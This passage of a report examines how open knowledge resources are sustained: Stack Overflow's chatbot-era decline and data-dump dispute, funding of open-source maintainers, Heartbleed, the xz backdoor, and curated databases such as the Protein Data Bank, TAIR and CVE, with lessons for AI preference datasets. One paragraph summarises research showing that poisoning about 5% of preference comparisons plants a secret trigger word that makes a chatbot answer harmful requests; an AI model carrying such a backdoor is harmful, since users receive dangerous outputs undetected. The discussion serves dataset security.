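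del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, separated ChatGPT's effect from the older decline by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was not officially available, and two were for mathematics, which it was still bad at. The method assumes that without ChatGPT, activity on all five would have kept moving in roughly the same way, as it had before the release.

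Stack Overflow went from about 60,000 questions and answers a week to 40,000 within six months, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier rate. Relative to the other sites, its activity was down 15% on average over the six months and about 25% by the end. The researchers consider 25% a minimum, since some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway. The result held when they left out the Russian and Chinese sites and when they allowed each site its own long-term trend.

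In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen used a different method and found a similar fall. They found no comparable drop in programming communities on the discussion site Reddit, where members have stronger social ties. Burtch and colleagues found a sharp fall in posts by new users, while del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found a drop of only about 8% in that group and larger falls among people who had posted before.

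There is no equally good estimate for later years, because chatbots have since become available in Russia and China and good at mathematics, so the comparison sites no longer work as controls. As a rough calculation, if Stack Overflow had kept losing about 7,000 weekly posts a year, as it did from 2016 to 2022, it would have had around 34,000 posts a week in July 2026. Instead, it had 1,442 questions in the whole month. The site would have shrunk without chatbots, but they are probably the main reason it has hardly any activity left.

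### Which questions disappeared

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions about Python programming by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions declined mainly on topics that Stack Overflow had already covered in depth, where a chatbot had plenty of text to learn from.

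Hard questions appear to have declined sharply too. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* puts the total number of questions in December 2025 at 3,862. If the Python shares held for the whole site, advanced questions fell by nearly nine tenths, from about 16,000 a month to 2,100, while basic ones fell from about 36,000 to 260. Hard or unusual questions had looked less affected in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that Neha Sharma and Simin Li found a 13.4% fall in posts on existing topics and a 3.9% rise in questions combining topics in new ways.

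The answers also changed after ChatGPT's release. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users for a year before and a year after the release. People who had mostly asked questions began to answer more, in wording closer to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of their answers. People who had mostly answered posted less. Recent voters may therefore have compared human answers with unlabeled chatbot answers, which makes their votes less useful as preference data.

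### The strike and the data dump

Stack Overflow used to upload its network's questions, answers and votes to the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, every three months. Anyone could download this "data dump" without an account, and researchers and AI developers relied on it. On 28 March 2023 the chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, had the upload switched off. The database engineer who did it, writing under the name AMtwo, later published part of their conversation. Chandrasekar asked whether the company knew who was downloading the data, and AMtwo told him it didn't. AMtwo also warned that users would notice a missing upload and advised telling them why beforehand. The company gave no explanation, and in May it laid off 58 people, including AMtwo.

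The site's elected volunteer moderators were struggling with a flood of AI-written answers, which the site had banned within a week of ChatGPT's release. At the end of May the company told them to stop suspending people on suspicion of posting such answers, and the policy it published differed from the one it had sent them privately. Many moderators and other users went on strike in June. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), based on 2,070 messages and interviews with 14 people, found that the anger went back years. In 2019, for example, the company had removed a well-known moderator without warning. One former moderator thought the same dispute over AI would not have led to a strike in 2015.

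During the strike, users noticed that the June upload of the data dump was missing. According to DevClass, the company's technology chief replied that it had stopped the uploads until it could set up "guardrails" against AI companies. The strikers added the data dump to their demands, and the uploads resumed within days. *The data dump diversion* (2023) quotes the company as saying it had "no intention of restricting/charging community members or other responsible users". The strike ended in August with an agreement that gave the community a larger role in decisions.

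In July 2024 the company moved the data dump from the Internet Archive to its own site. Users now have to log in and agree that the file is for projects that "do not include training a large language model", according to Archive Team's *Stack Exchange*. A commenter in *Timeline for Announcing a change to the data-dump process* calculated that copying the whole network would take 364 downloads. Researchers can therefore no longer download newer votes from the company to train an open reward model if it is built on a language model, as most are.

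By then the company was selling AI developers access to its content. It announced a partnership with Google in early 2024 and one with OpenAI that May, which gave OpenAI continuous access through a paid service. *Reddit and Stack Overflow Ask AI Devs to Pay for Data* reports that Chandrasekar had argued AI companies should pay so that the money could go "back into our communities". Many contributors were unconvinced. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) reports that votes against the OpenAI announcement on the company's forum outnumbered votes for it by 1,065.

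Some contributors deleted their answers or replaced them with gibberish. Moderators restored the text, and the company banned some of these contributors. Techzine doubted that deleting the answers would have kept them from AI developers, since older copies probably existed.

### What the share-alike licence protected

Contributors publish their answers under CC BY-SA, a share-alike licence that allows commercial use and requires credit. The licence protected the public's right to keep, republish and build on data dumps that had already been released. When the company seemed likely to restrict access, volunteers spread copies through file-sharing networks. The licence also allowed a rival to import the whole archive. Codidact, a non-profit alternative that former Stack Exchange users began building after the 2019 dispute, chose not to do so on a large scale because it had too few volunteers,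 and it has remained small. One of the people who set up a site there told Wu and colleagues that communities fragment rather than migrate.

The licence did not require Stack Overflow to keep publishing convenient copies. AMtwo argues that the new conditions violate CC BY-SA, which lets people use the material for any purpose. But the company threatens only to refuse future downloads to anyone who passes the file on for training, so it is restricting a service more than claiming a right over the text. Mozilla's terms for Common Voice raise much the same problem. A project could avoid this problem by signing a contract with an outside archive that promises regular public copies. Stack Overflow's founders had promised to use an outside archive, but their successors could drop it.

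Contributors also had little protection against AI developers. The licence allows companies to profit from the answers, and contributors can't revoke it. Its main conditions are that users credit the author and share adaptations under the same licence. These are hard to apply to a model trained on millions of answers, which may reproduce none of them word for word. As with Wikipedia's licence, the conditions do not apply at all where training counts as fair use. OpenAI promised to credit Stack Overflow when ChatGPT used its content, but the promise was part of a commercial deal between the two companies, and contributors could not enforce it.

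### Convenience or resentment

People may have stopped contributing because they no longer needed the site, or because they resented others profiting from their work. The evidence for the first explanation is much stronger. Activity had already fallen by a quarter, relative to the comparison sites, by the end of April 2023, before users learned about the missing data dump and about a year before the deals with Google and OpenAI. The early losses were also greatest for widely used programming languages, where chatbots are most helpful, and resentment would not obviously produce that pattern. People who answer questions may have left partly because there were fewer questions and fewer readers, much as Chinese-language Wikipedia editors contributed less when they lost their audience.

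When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of Stack Overflow, the question and any sign of whether the answer worked go to the company that runs the chatbot. Open alignment datasets lose these judgments because they are now private. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the company's competitors can't learn from this feedback either.

There is plenty of evidence that contributors felt resentful, but little that this reduced their contributions. Scholtz and colleagues found almost entirely negative comments about credit and pay, but the 81 posts they studied came from people who had chosen to respond to the company's announcements, and they make no causal claim. One contributor interviewed by Pang and colleagues felt "betrayed" that the platform had sold his work. Some of Wu and colleagues' interviewees said they had contributed less since the strike. With activity already collapsing,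 the loss of a few hundred angry experts would be hard to detect in the totals, although it could do more harm than losing the same number of casual users.

The best causal evidence comes from the photography platform Unsplash, which in August 2020 released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train AI. Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data*, compared 8,298 photographers who had pictures in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures had met the same criteria but were left out. Those in the dataset then uploaded 1.1 fewer pictures a month than expected, a drop of 38%. The monthly reduction was about 1.2 pictures for people with professional equipment and 0.7 for others. In a smaller sample, photographers did not post less on Instagram, so they seem to have been avoiding Unsplash rather than giving up photography.

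Photographers in the dataset had previously been uploading about three times as many pictures as the other group, though both groups' rates had been steady for 18 months. The study is good evidence that people can withdraw when a platform offers their work for AI training. The size of the effect is a poor guide to Stack Overflow, because photographers sell the kind of images that AI generators make, while few programmers make a living from writing short answers to strangers' questions. Unsplash also gave the dataset away, so the study does not test how people react when a platform sells their work.

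Some contributors asked to be paid, but small payments can reduce voluntary effort, an effect economists call crowding out. In an experiment published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini had Israeli students collect money for charity. Students promised 1% of what they raised collected less than those promised nothing, and those promised 10% collected more than the 1% group but no more than the unpaid group. In a Swedish study from 2008, offering women a small payment to become blood donors lowered the share who agreed from 52% to 30%, but letting them give the money to charity removed the effect. The evidence is mixed, since later field studies mostly found that rewards bring in more blood donors.

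These experiments concern payments to volunteers, while at Stack Overflow the money went to the company, so they are better evidence about the remedy than about the cause of the decline. Many of the contributors in Wu and colleagues' study objected to losing the open data dump, their credit and their say in decisions, not to the company making money. The company could have sold AI developers a faster service and left the free copies alone, as the Wikimedia Foundation does. This would probably not have brought the easy questions back, but it would have given the remaining experts less reason to leave and kept the newest votes available for open research.

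## Open-source software: overworked maintainers and who pays them

Open-source software is code that anyone may use, change and share. It has kept its users while Stack Overflow has lost most of its activity, and nearly every commercial program now contains open-source code. But it has too few maintainers, and some components that run on millions of computers depend on one or two people who maintain them in their spare time.

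### A large value and a small workforce

In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated what it would cost to replace open-source software, because economists can't value free software by multiplying its price by the quantity sold. As The Decoder's *Study* explains, they combined data on the open-source code inside companies' products with data on the code on companies' websites. They used the length of each package (a reusable piece of software) to estimate the work needed to write it, and priced that work at programmers' wages.

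Rewriting every widely used package once would cost $4.15 billion. If each company had to write its own copy of every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion. For example, a package that costs $1 million to write and has 2,000 corporate users adds $1 million to the first figure and $2 billion to the second.

The $8.8 trillion figure probably overstates what users would lose, because many companies would share the cost of a replacement, buy one or do without. However, the study left out operating systems, which would raise the figure. Even if the true benefit is only a hundredth of the estimate, it is still about 20 times what the code would cost to write.

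About 3,000 people, 5% of the developers in the study, produced 96% of the $8.8 trillion in value, mostly because they contributed to many packages. Paying each of them $150,000 a year would cost about $450 million, which the software industry could easily afford. Employers probably already pay many of them for this work. The study shows who wrote the code, but not which of them need money.

### What maintainers report

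Tidelift, which paid maintainers out of business customers' subscriptions, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024. Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 60% were unpaid, including 16% who did not want pay, and only 12% earned most or all of their income from maintaining software. Of the unpaid maintainers, 61% worked alone, compared with 26% of the paid ones. Pay may help a project attract more maintainers, but larger projects may also find it easier to raise money.

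Grams reports in *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless* that 60% of the maintainers Tidelift surveyed had quit or considered quitting. The figure was almost identical in Tidelift's two earlier surveys. In the second of these, which Tidelift ran in late 2022, 22% had quit a project and 36% had considered it, according to Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*. Their most common reasons were other priorities in life and work (54%), loss of interest (51%), burnout (44%) and too little pay (38%).

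Money therefore matters, but it was only the fourth most common reason. The Linux Foundation's *Open source maintainers* likewise reports that maintainers ranked learning, creative work and making an impact above getting paid. A salary can let maintainers give up their other jobs, but it can't restore their interest in a project that has become dull.

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which pays for work on open-source software, received 536 replies to a survey in spring 2024. In *What open source maintainers shared with us*, Swillus reports that 33% of respondents were unpaid and wanted pay, about 30% earned too little from the work to live on, and 31% worked alone. GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund* uses the first figure to claim that a third of maintainers are unpaid. That is too low, because it leaves out unpaid maintainers who don't want pay.

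Neither survey can show how common these problems are among all maintainers, because the respondents chose to take part. The German agency was designing a paid fellowship, which would interest people who wanted money. Tidelift's sample had a similar bias, since 19% of respondents received income from Tidelift, according to *Survey finds compensation drives better open source software security behavior*. People who had given up open source altogether were unlikely to reply to either, which would make quitting look rarer than it is. A single survey also can't show whether paying a maintainer would have kept them working.

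*BurnRiSc* (2026) proposes looking for signs of burnout in projects' public records, so that researchers don't have to recruit participants for every study. One of the open questions it lists is whether burnout falls when a project joins a foundation or finds steady funding.

For *Burnout in Open Source*, the psychologist Miranda Heath looked more closely at the causes of burnout by reading the academic literature, interviewing developers and analysing 50 pieces by members of the community. Many described a "double-shift", a full day's paid work followed by hours of requests from strangers, some of them insulting. Conscientious people found it hardest to refuse. This is good evidence of how burnout develops, though people who write publicly about it may have had worse experiences than most.

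### OpenSSL before Heartbleed

OpenSSL encrypts connections to a large share of websites. At the end of 2011 it gained a "heartbeat" feature, a short message that one computer sends to check that another is still connected. The sender states how long the message is, and the other computer sends the same text back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the actual length. An attacker could send one letter, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive the letter followed by whatever came next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

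One developer reviewed the change and missed the mistake, which remained in released versions for two years until researchers at Google and the security company Codenomicon independently found it. The flaw, which Codenomicon named Heartbleed, became public in April 2014.

Steve Marquess, who managed OpenSSL's money, wrote afterwards that the project usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. Consulting contracts brought in more, but only one developer worked on the software full time. Banks, governments and internet companies relied on OpenSSL, and each could assume that somebody else was paying for it.

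Within weeks, the Linux Foundation persuaded about a dozen large companies to promise $100,000 a year each for three years to neglected projects, through the Core Infrastructure Initiative. The money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. In a 2020 study of OpenSSL's history, James Walden found that the project became more active after Heartbleed, simplified its code and adopted better working practices. OpenSSL also received much attention and volunteer help at the same time, so the money wasn't the only cause, but the improvement was still large for the cost of a few salaries.

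### How an attacker took over xz

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for well over a decade, unpaid and largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. The next spring, accounts with no history in the project complained about Collin's slowness and called for a new maintainer. Collin answered in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited his ability to care about the work, and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". The complaints continued, and by early 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions.

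In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of xz with a backdoor, hidden code that let anyone with a secret key run commands on certain Linux servers. Part of the code was in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor in late March. By then it had mainly reached experimental versions of Linux. Investigators generally believe that the complaining accounts were part of the attack, but nobody has publicly established who was behind it.

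People often advise exhausted maintainers to share the work with whoever offers to help, and the attacker took advantage of this. A second trusted reviewer might have caught the backdoor, but few small projects have one. Grams reports that the developers of SLSA, a set of security standards, dropped a requirement that two people review every change because so many maintainers work alone.

Restricting newcomers would not have stopped the attack either, because the malicious releases came from an account the project already trusted (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). Chiang argues that projects lack reviewers and proper control over who can publish.

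### Retirement and the flood of AI contributions

Kubernetes is a system for running software across many computers. About half of the organisations that use it relied on Ingress NGINX to direct incoming internet traffic to their software. For years, one or two people maintained Ingress NGINX after work and at weekends. In 2024 they announced a plan to replace it, hoping to attract help, but Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) reports that too few people volunteered. Maintenance ended in March 2026.

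The project is an especially clear case of free-riding, because its users included companies of every size and had received repeated warnings. Kubernetes belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which collects fees from hundreds of companies, but those fees did not provide this component with enough staff. By the end, according to Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026), flaws in the basic design had made further maintenance unreasonable "even if resources did materialize".

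AI tools have made it much easier to send code to a project than to review it. The Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reports that 59% of maintainers were receiving more contributions. They judged about 25% of proposed code changes to be low-quality AI output, and 31% in large projects. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that in projects with more than 50 contributors, burnout had become the main worry about AI-assisted work, and 64% of maintainers found that reviews took longer. The survey covered 234 people, some of them contributors rather than maintainers, and the percentages of low-quality submissions are respondents' own estimates.

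Better AI changes the work maintainers face. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, complained in 2025 that worthless AI reports of security flaws were overwhelming the project, and in 2026 it stopped paying rewards for reports. By April, he said that the worthless reports had stopped and that he was receiving more and more very good ones, nearly all written with AI (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Good reports make the software safer, but a person still has to deal with each of them. GitHub and Microsoft tried to take over some of that work in a pilot for six projects, which reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

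### Who pays

People and companies can make regular payments to maintainers through GitHub Sponsors. Companies that join the Open Source Pledge promise to pay at least a set amount each year for each developer they employ. Foundations collect money from member companies, and the Sovereign Tech Agency spends public money. Some projects also pay outside contributors themselves. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, did so until November 2026.

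| Source | Amount | Duration | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GitHub Sponsors** | Mostly small monthly payments | Until the sponsor cancels | Slight, short-lived rise in activity |
| **Open Source Pledge** | At least $2,000 a year per developer employed | Companies renew it yearly | Reports of money paid, not of results |
| **Core Infrastructure Initiative** | $100,000 a year per company | Three years at first | OpenSSL improved, with no comparison group |
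| **Sovereign Tech Agency** | About €23 million for some 60 projects in its first two years | Fixed contracts; the first fellowship lasted one year | Individual accounts of faster work |
| **ESLint's contributor pool** | $51,180 from 2022 to 2025 | Under five years | Repeat contributors and new team members, by its own account |

In Tidelift's 2024 survey, only 3% of maintainers had income from foundations and 1% from governments, while 5% received donations from companies other than their employer.

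HeroDevs' *Open Source Pledge 2026* announces $739,137 for open source in the company's third year of giving. That could pay several full-time maintainers, but the company could cut its giving in its next budget. HeroDevs also sells security support for discontinued software, including Ingress NGINX. Companies that would not help fund the shared version can now pay for a private one, which suggests that a lack of incentive held them back more than a lack of money.

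The Sovereign Tech Agency has the steadiest backing, but it usually pays for fixed-term work. In *Sovereign Tech Fellowship for Freedesktop Tasks*, Matthias (2026), one of its fellows, writes that longer paid hours let him answer contributors and bug reports much faster and might help him find co-maintainers. He also stresses that the fellowship will end. Most respondents to the agency's survey thought twelve months was a reasonable length, so short terms are partly what maintainers asked for. These terms suit someone clearing a backlog better than a project that will need attention for decades.

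Advocates want to extend the German model across the European Union. Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) describes a proposal for at least €350 million over seven years. At €150,000 per person, €50 million a year would pay about 330 maintainers. The Sovereign Tech Agency has begun a pilot and, in its *EU Sovereign Tech Fund Survey*, asked developers to name important projects by the end of November 2026.

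### Whether payment changes the work

Maintainers may welcome donations of a few dollars a month, but they can't quit their jobs for them, and the money does not appear to make projects much more active. In 2020 Cassandra Overney and colleagues found 25,885 projects on GitHub that asked for donations, but no clear evidence that the money increased activity. Two years later Xunhui Zhang and colleagues studied more than 22,000 sponsorships on GitHub Sponsors and found that activity rose slightly for a short time and that well-known developers attracted most of the sponsors.

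Salaries look more promising. In a 2024 study of the programming language Rust, Yuxia Zhang and colleagues found that paid developers contributed more often than volunteers and were more likely to become long-term contributors. But companies tend to hire people who already seem committed, so the study can't show how much of the difference pay caused.

ESLint's *Retiring the contributor pool* (2026) credits its payments to contributors with bringing people back and introducing the project to future team members, though most first-time contributors had never heard of the scheme. Payments grew from $7,900 in 2022 to $24,680 in 2025. Then AI-written code began to dominate the submissions. The team had decided to pay only for human work, but could no longer identify it reliably, and strangers began accusing one another of cheating. ESLint ended the scheme because checking submissions took too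 much time. A feedback project that paid for each comparison would have the same problem, since a participant could easily let a chatbot choose.

Payment can also upset the people who don't receive it. In 2006 supporters of Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, paid two release managers to work full time for about a month each. The release was still four months late, and one manager reported that some volunteers who objected had sharply reduced their own work. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding* (2024) lists such changes in motivation as one reason the effect of grants is hard to measure.

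Heath adds that a funder may take control, which can itself cause burnout because people cope worse when they have little say over their work. Her example is RubyGems, a service for sharing Ruby code, whose long-standing maintainers lost control of it in a dispute she attributes to pressure from funders. She suggests that projects get money from several independent sources and make decisions collectively. Both would make it harder for a company to take control, though maintainers would have to spend more time on applications and meetings.

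### Why a stale dataset attracts less money

People usually notice when software breaks, because a page won't load or a payment fails. Security flaws are the main exception. Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years, and the Kubernetes project warned that Ingress NGINX users might discover their problem only after an attack. But once somebody finds such a flaw, others can reproduce it, and every company that runs the software has an urgent reason to want it fixed, which is why OpenSSL got its funding.

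A preference dataset can go stale without any such emergency. The file still opens, training still finishes, and the reward model still produces plausible scores. Meta could measure how quickly its reward models lost accuracy only because it kept buying new comparisons. A developer who trains on an old open dataset and gets a mediocre chatbot may just as easily blame the starting model or the training method.

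Correcting errors brings little visible reward either. Song and colleagues' repairs to HH-RLHF, for example, barely raised accuracy on its test set. The repairs may have helped more than this result shows, since the test set has errors too, but a company would struggle to justify paying for them on this evidence.

Deliberate damage could also be hard to detect. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that altering about 5% of the comparisons in a preference dataset could give the trained chatbot a backdoor, a secret word that makes it answer harmful requests. The chatbot otherwise behaves normally, so users would have no clue like Freund's slow login. An overworked dataset maintainer who accepted a stranger's help would run much the same risk as Collin.

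Dataset maintainers probably receive fewer angry messages than software maintainers, because fewer people notice their mistakes. More of their work is moderation and running servers, as it was for OpenAssistant. But users who don't complain also have no obvious reason to pay for maintenance.

Maintainers could test the dataset every three months by collecting 400 new comparisons of current models' answers and publishing how often a reward model trained on the dataset agrees with them. At the price Meta is thought to have paid, each round of labels would cost about $2,400. The margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, small enough to detect a 15-point drop like Meta's.

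## Scientific and security databases with paid curators

Some open databases have for decades employed professional curators, who check new records, correct mistakes and keep the format consistent. Most open preference datasets lack this upkeep. Three of the curated databases have had very different financial histories.

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) stores the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, and has received public grants since it opened in 1971. The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) collects what biologists have learned about the genes of thale cress, a weed that plant scientists use as a standard laboratory species. TAIR began charging its users after it lost its main grant. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list that gives each known software flaw a unique identifier, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed, so that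 people can be sure they mean the same flaw. The list depends on one US government contract, which nearly lapsed in April 2025.

| | Protein Data Bank | TAIR | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Money** | About $7.5 million for the US centre's main work in 2023 | $860,000 a year, within a year of the first subscriptions | A contract worth $57.8 million in total, covering more than one year and some related programmes |
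| **People** | Professional curators at regional centres | Four staff remained when the grant ended | Staff of the non-profit MITRE, guided by a volunteer board |
| **Funders** | Public agencies, research institutes and a charity in several countries | Universities, governments, companies and individual researchers | The US government |
| **Access** | Free, with no limits on use | New data mainly for subscribers, free to everyone after a year | Free |

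### How journals keep the Protein Data Bank supplied

At first, researchers could choose whether to deposit their structures. Some deposited them to protect the data from loss or have it checked for errors, and others to share it, according to Berman and Burley's *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*. By the 1980s it was clear that without firmer rules, science would probably lose valuable data. The biochemist Fred Richards and colleagues drew up a petition to make deposit a condition of publication, and in 1989 the International Union of Crystallography issued guidelines. Most journals eventually refused to publish a new structure without its PDB number, and many funders required the researchers they funded to deposit their structures.

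Compulsory deposit solves the supply problem by changing laboratories' incentives to share. When deposit was voluntary, a laboratory that shared its structures helped its competitors and got little in return. Now it has to share its data to publish, and so do its competitors. Journals are well placed to require deposit because the researchers have already done the experiment and want the paper published. A single strict journal might have lost authors to more relaxed ones, but that risk shrank as others adopted the same rule.

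The archive grew from 957 structures in 1992 to more than 230,000 by early 2025. Better equipment explains much of the growth, so these totals don't show how much the rule contributed. But about 84% of the structures in the archive in January 2023 came from published papers, so journal rules can cover most of them. Drug companies, which depend much less on publishing, keep many of their structures private.

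AI companies are in much the same position as drug companies. Conferences could refuse papers about models trained on new preference data unless the researchers deposited the data, which would probably bring in more datasets from universities. But Meta self-published its Llama 2 report, so no journal could demand the comparisons behind it. Funders have more power over the people they pay, and a foundation could require anyone who collects feedback with its money to deposit that feedback, provided their contracts with data vendors allow it.

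### What a curator can check

Curators at the Protein Data Bank (PDB) check each new structure for internal contradictions, compare its sequence with other databases and standardise the names of its parts. Software then produces a validation report on the structure. The report goes to the depositors, then to the journal's editors and reviewers, and finally to users. Since 2008, researchers who determine structures with X-rays have also had to deposit their measurements, so the software can test how well each structure fits them. The PDB introduced similar rules for two other methods in 2010 and 2016.

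A protein's structure can be hard to determine, but specialists broadly agree on what evidence would settle a dispute. The same is true of the gene data in TAIR, whose curators record experimental findings from published papers. A curator of preference data, by contrast, can show that an annotator ignored the instructions but often has no evidence that a preference was wrong.

Paid curators would still be useful for a feedback dataset, but they should mostly check the records and leave people's preferences unchanged. They could confirm which model wrote each answer, remove personal details and check that the published instructions match those annotators received. They could also publish a validation report, modelled on the PDB's, with each new batch of comparisons, showing how often annotators agreed, where they lived and which items divided them. Users could then decide whether to leave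 out disputed items, whereas NVIDIA removed such items from HelpSteer3-Preference before publishing it.

### The archive's costs and funders

In 2023 the American centre of the Protein Data Bank (PDB) budgeted about $2.8 million for receiving and checking new structures, $2.2 million for preserving the archive and $2.5 million for distributing it. Processing cost roughly $420 per new structure, and preservation cost $10 per stored structure. Nearly all users pay nothing and deposit nothing, since structural biologists probably make up less than 1% of them. This free-riding does little harm because grants cover the cost of serving users, which is about 30 cents a year per visiting internet address.

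Berman and Burley, who both work for the American centre, estimate that replacing the archive would cost about $21 billion. The figure assumes that determining each structure again would cost $100,000 on average, according to RCSB PDB's *Impact*. Like the $8.8 trillion estimate for open-source software, it measures the cost of repeating all the work, which nobody would need to do.

Studies of new drugs are better evidence of the archive's value. US regulators approved 171 new small-molecule drugs from 2010 to 2018, and the PDB held structures for about 88% of the molecules these drugs act on. Developers used such structures to design more than 70% of the drugs. Without the archive, some companies would presumably have worked out the structures themselves, but many would have repeated the same experiments. The archive also supplied the training data for AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system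 for predicting protein structures.

The archive's partners estimated that keeping the data costs 1% to 2% as much as producing it. In wwPDB (2016), they supported the idea that research funders should reserve a percentage of their spending for such archives. The American centre's figures fit the estimate. The 6,698 structures it processed in 2023 would have cost $670 million to produce at $100,000 each, and its $7.5 million is 1.1% of that.

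This percentage would be far too low for a preference dataset. For example, 1% of the cost of replacing HH-RLHF's training pairs would pay a curator for only a month or two. The PDB can spread its staff costs over a huge archive, and other people's research grants pay for the experiments. The maintainers of a preference dataset have to buy comparisons unless they can persuade other organisations to deposit theirs.

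Since 2003, centres in the United States, Britain and Japan have run the Protein Data Bank together, and a Chinese centre recently joined as an associate member. Each centre processes the structures submitted from its own part of the world. Three federal agencies fund the American centre. The British centre receives money from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, the Wellcome Trust, two British research councils and the European Union. Japanese public agencies fund the Japanese one.

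No single funder can therefore close the whole archive, and a charter commits the centres to common standards and free access. The American centre handles about 40% of new structures and safeguards the main archive, so a sudden loss of US money would still cause serious disruption. But the other centres could take over much more easily because they already have trained curators and use the same deposit software. compar:IA's partnerships with other countries could develop into a similar arrangement if the partners agreed on a similar charter.

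### TAIR's subscriptions

From 1999, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for almost all of TAIR's work. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) recounts how the staff learned in 2009 that the NSF would cut its support by a quarter each year and end it in 2013. The NSF and a British research council then funded a new project, Araport, which gathered data and tools from many independent groups. Araport took much of its information about genes from TAIR but did not replace the curators who produced that information.

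Reiser and colleagues blame this kind of decision on grant programmes that reward innovation over maintenance. They cite a study of 326 biological databases from a 1997 list, which found that 62.3% were "dead" 18 years later. The survivors tended to have direct government or institutional support, while those that had died or were struggling relied more on temporary grants.

TAIR's four remaining staff founded a non-profit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, in September 2013 and began collecting subscriptions the following January. They had already asked companies for voluntary sponsorship and concluded that this rewarded free-riders. Charging researchers to submit data would not have raised enough, because the curators entered most of it.

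TAIR's staff based each university's price on how much it used the site. If a university accounted for 1% of the use, its price would start from about 1% of the money TAIR needed. They didn't base prices on size because some small universities with large plant biology departments used TAIR more than much bigger ones did. Subscribers get new data in weekly updates. Everyone else can view a few pages of recent data a month, and can download data for free once it has been in TAIR for a year. The staff also promised free access for students on courses that use TAIR and for the lowest-income countries.

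Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 a year, close to TAIR's annual budget when it started. Universities and other non-profit institutions supplied 55% of this, the Chinese and Swiss governments 27% and companies 16%, with individuals paying the rest. Academic institutions renewed 98% of their subscriptions. The cost was also spread across more countries, although China and the United States together supplied 61% of the subscription money from institutions and governments while accounting for 43% of the use.

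The new charges had little visible effect on use. TAIR had 401,471 visits in about ten weeks of autumn 2013 and 392,242 in the same weeks of 2015, a fall of 2%, while page views rose. The number of researchers submitting data each year rose from 97 to 123. These figures come from TAIR's own staff and cover less than two years of subscriptions. They also can't show how many people needed recent data and gave up when they reached the monthly limit. TAIR celebrated its 25th anniversary in November 2024, and Phoenix Bioinformatics' *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* (2024) credits the subscriptions with its survival.

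Delayed release kept more of TAIR open than closing it would have, but researchers without a subscription have to work with older information. They can usually manage, because a year-old finding about a gene is still useful. Feedback data goes out of date much faster, so subscribers would probably pay to get it just three months early. The public would wait much less time than TAIR's nonsubscribers do, but would get comparisons better suited to audits and early training than to the newest models.

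Subscriptions to a feedback dataset would also be harder to sell. Reiser and colleagues acknowledge that TAIR already had tens of thousands of users and was the main source of its kind of data. But AI developers can buy their own comparisons or use AI feedback instead. Even if a feedback dataset matched TAIR's income of $860,000, that would buy only about 150,000 comparisons at Meta's estimated price, with nothing left for staff.

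### The near lapse of CVE

CVE has many contributors but only one funder. Software companies and other organisations that act as numbering authorities assign numbers to new flaws, and MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the central system. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it from year to year, as CVE board member Tod Beardsley explains in an article for the security company runZero (2026).

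In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire with no renewal in place. CISA extended it by 11 months at the last moment. The whole contract, with its optional extensions, was worth $57.8 million, according to CADE's *CISA extends MITRE’s CVE program for 11 months*. Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, later called the near lapse a "workflow issue" and denied that anyone had intended to stop the funding, as CPO Magazine reported. That may well be true, but it means a delay in one agency's paperwork could have stopped a service that security teams around the world use every day.

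People began setting up alternatives immediately. Several CVE board members launched the CVE Foundation, a non-profit intended to run the programme with money from several sources. The foundation later appealed for donations in *Join Us in Strengthening the Future of CVE*. Luxembourg's computer security centre introduced a decentralised numbering system, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*.

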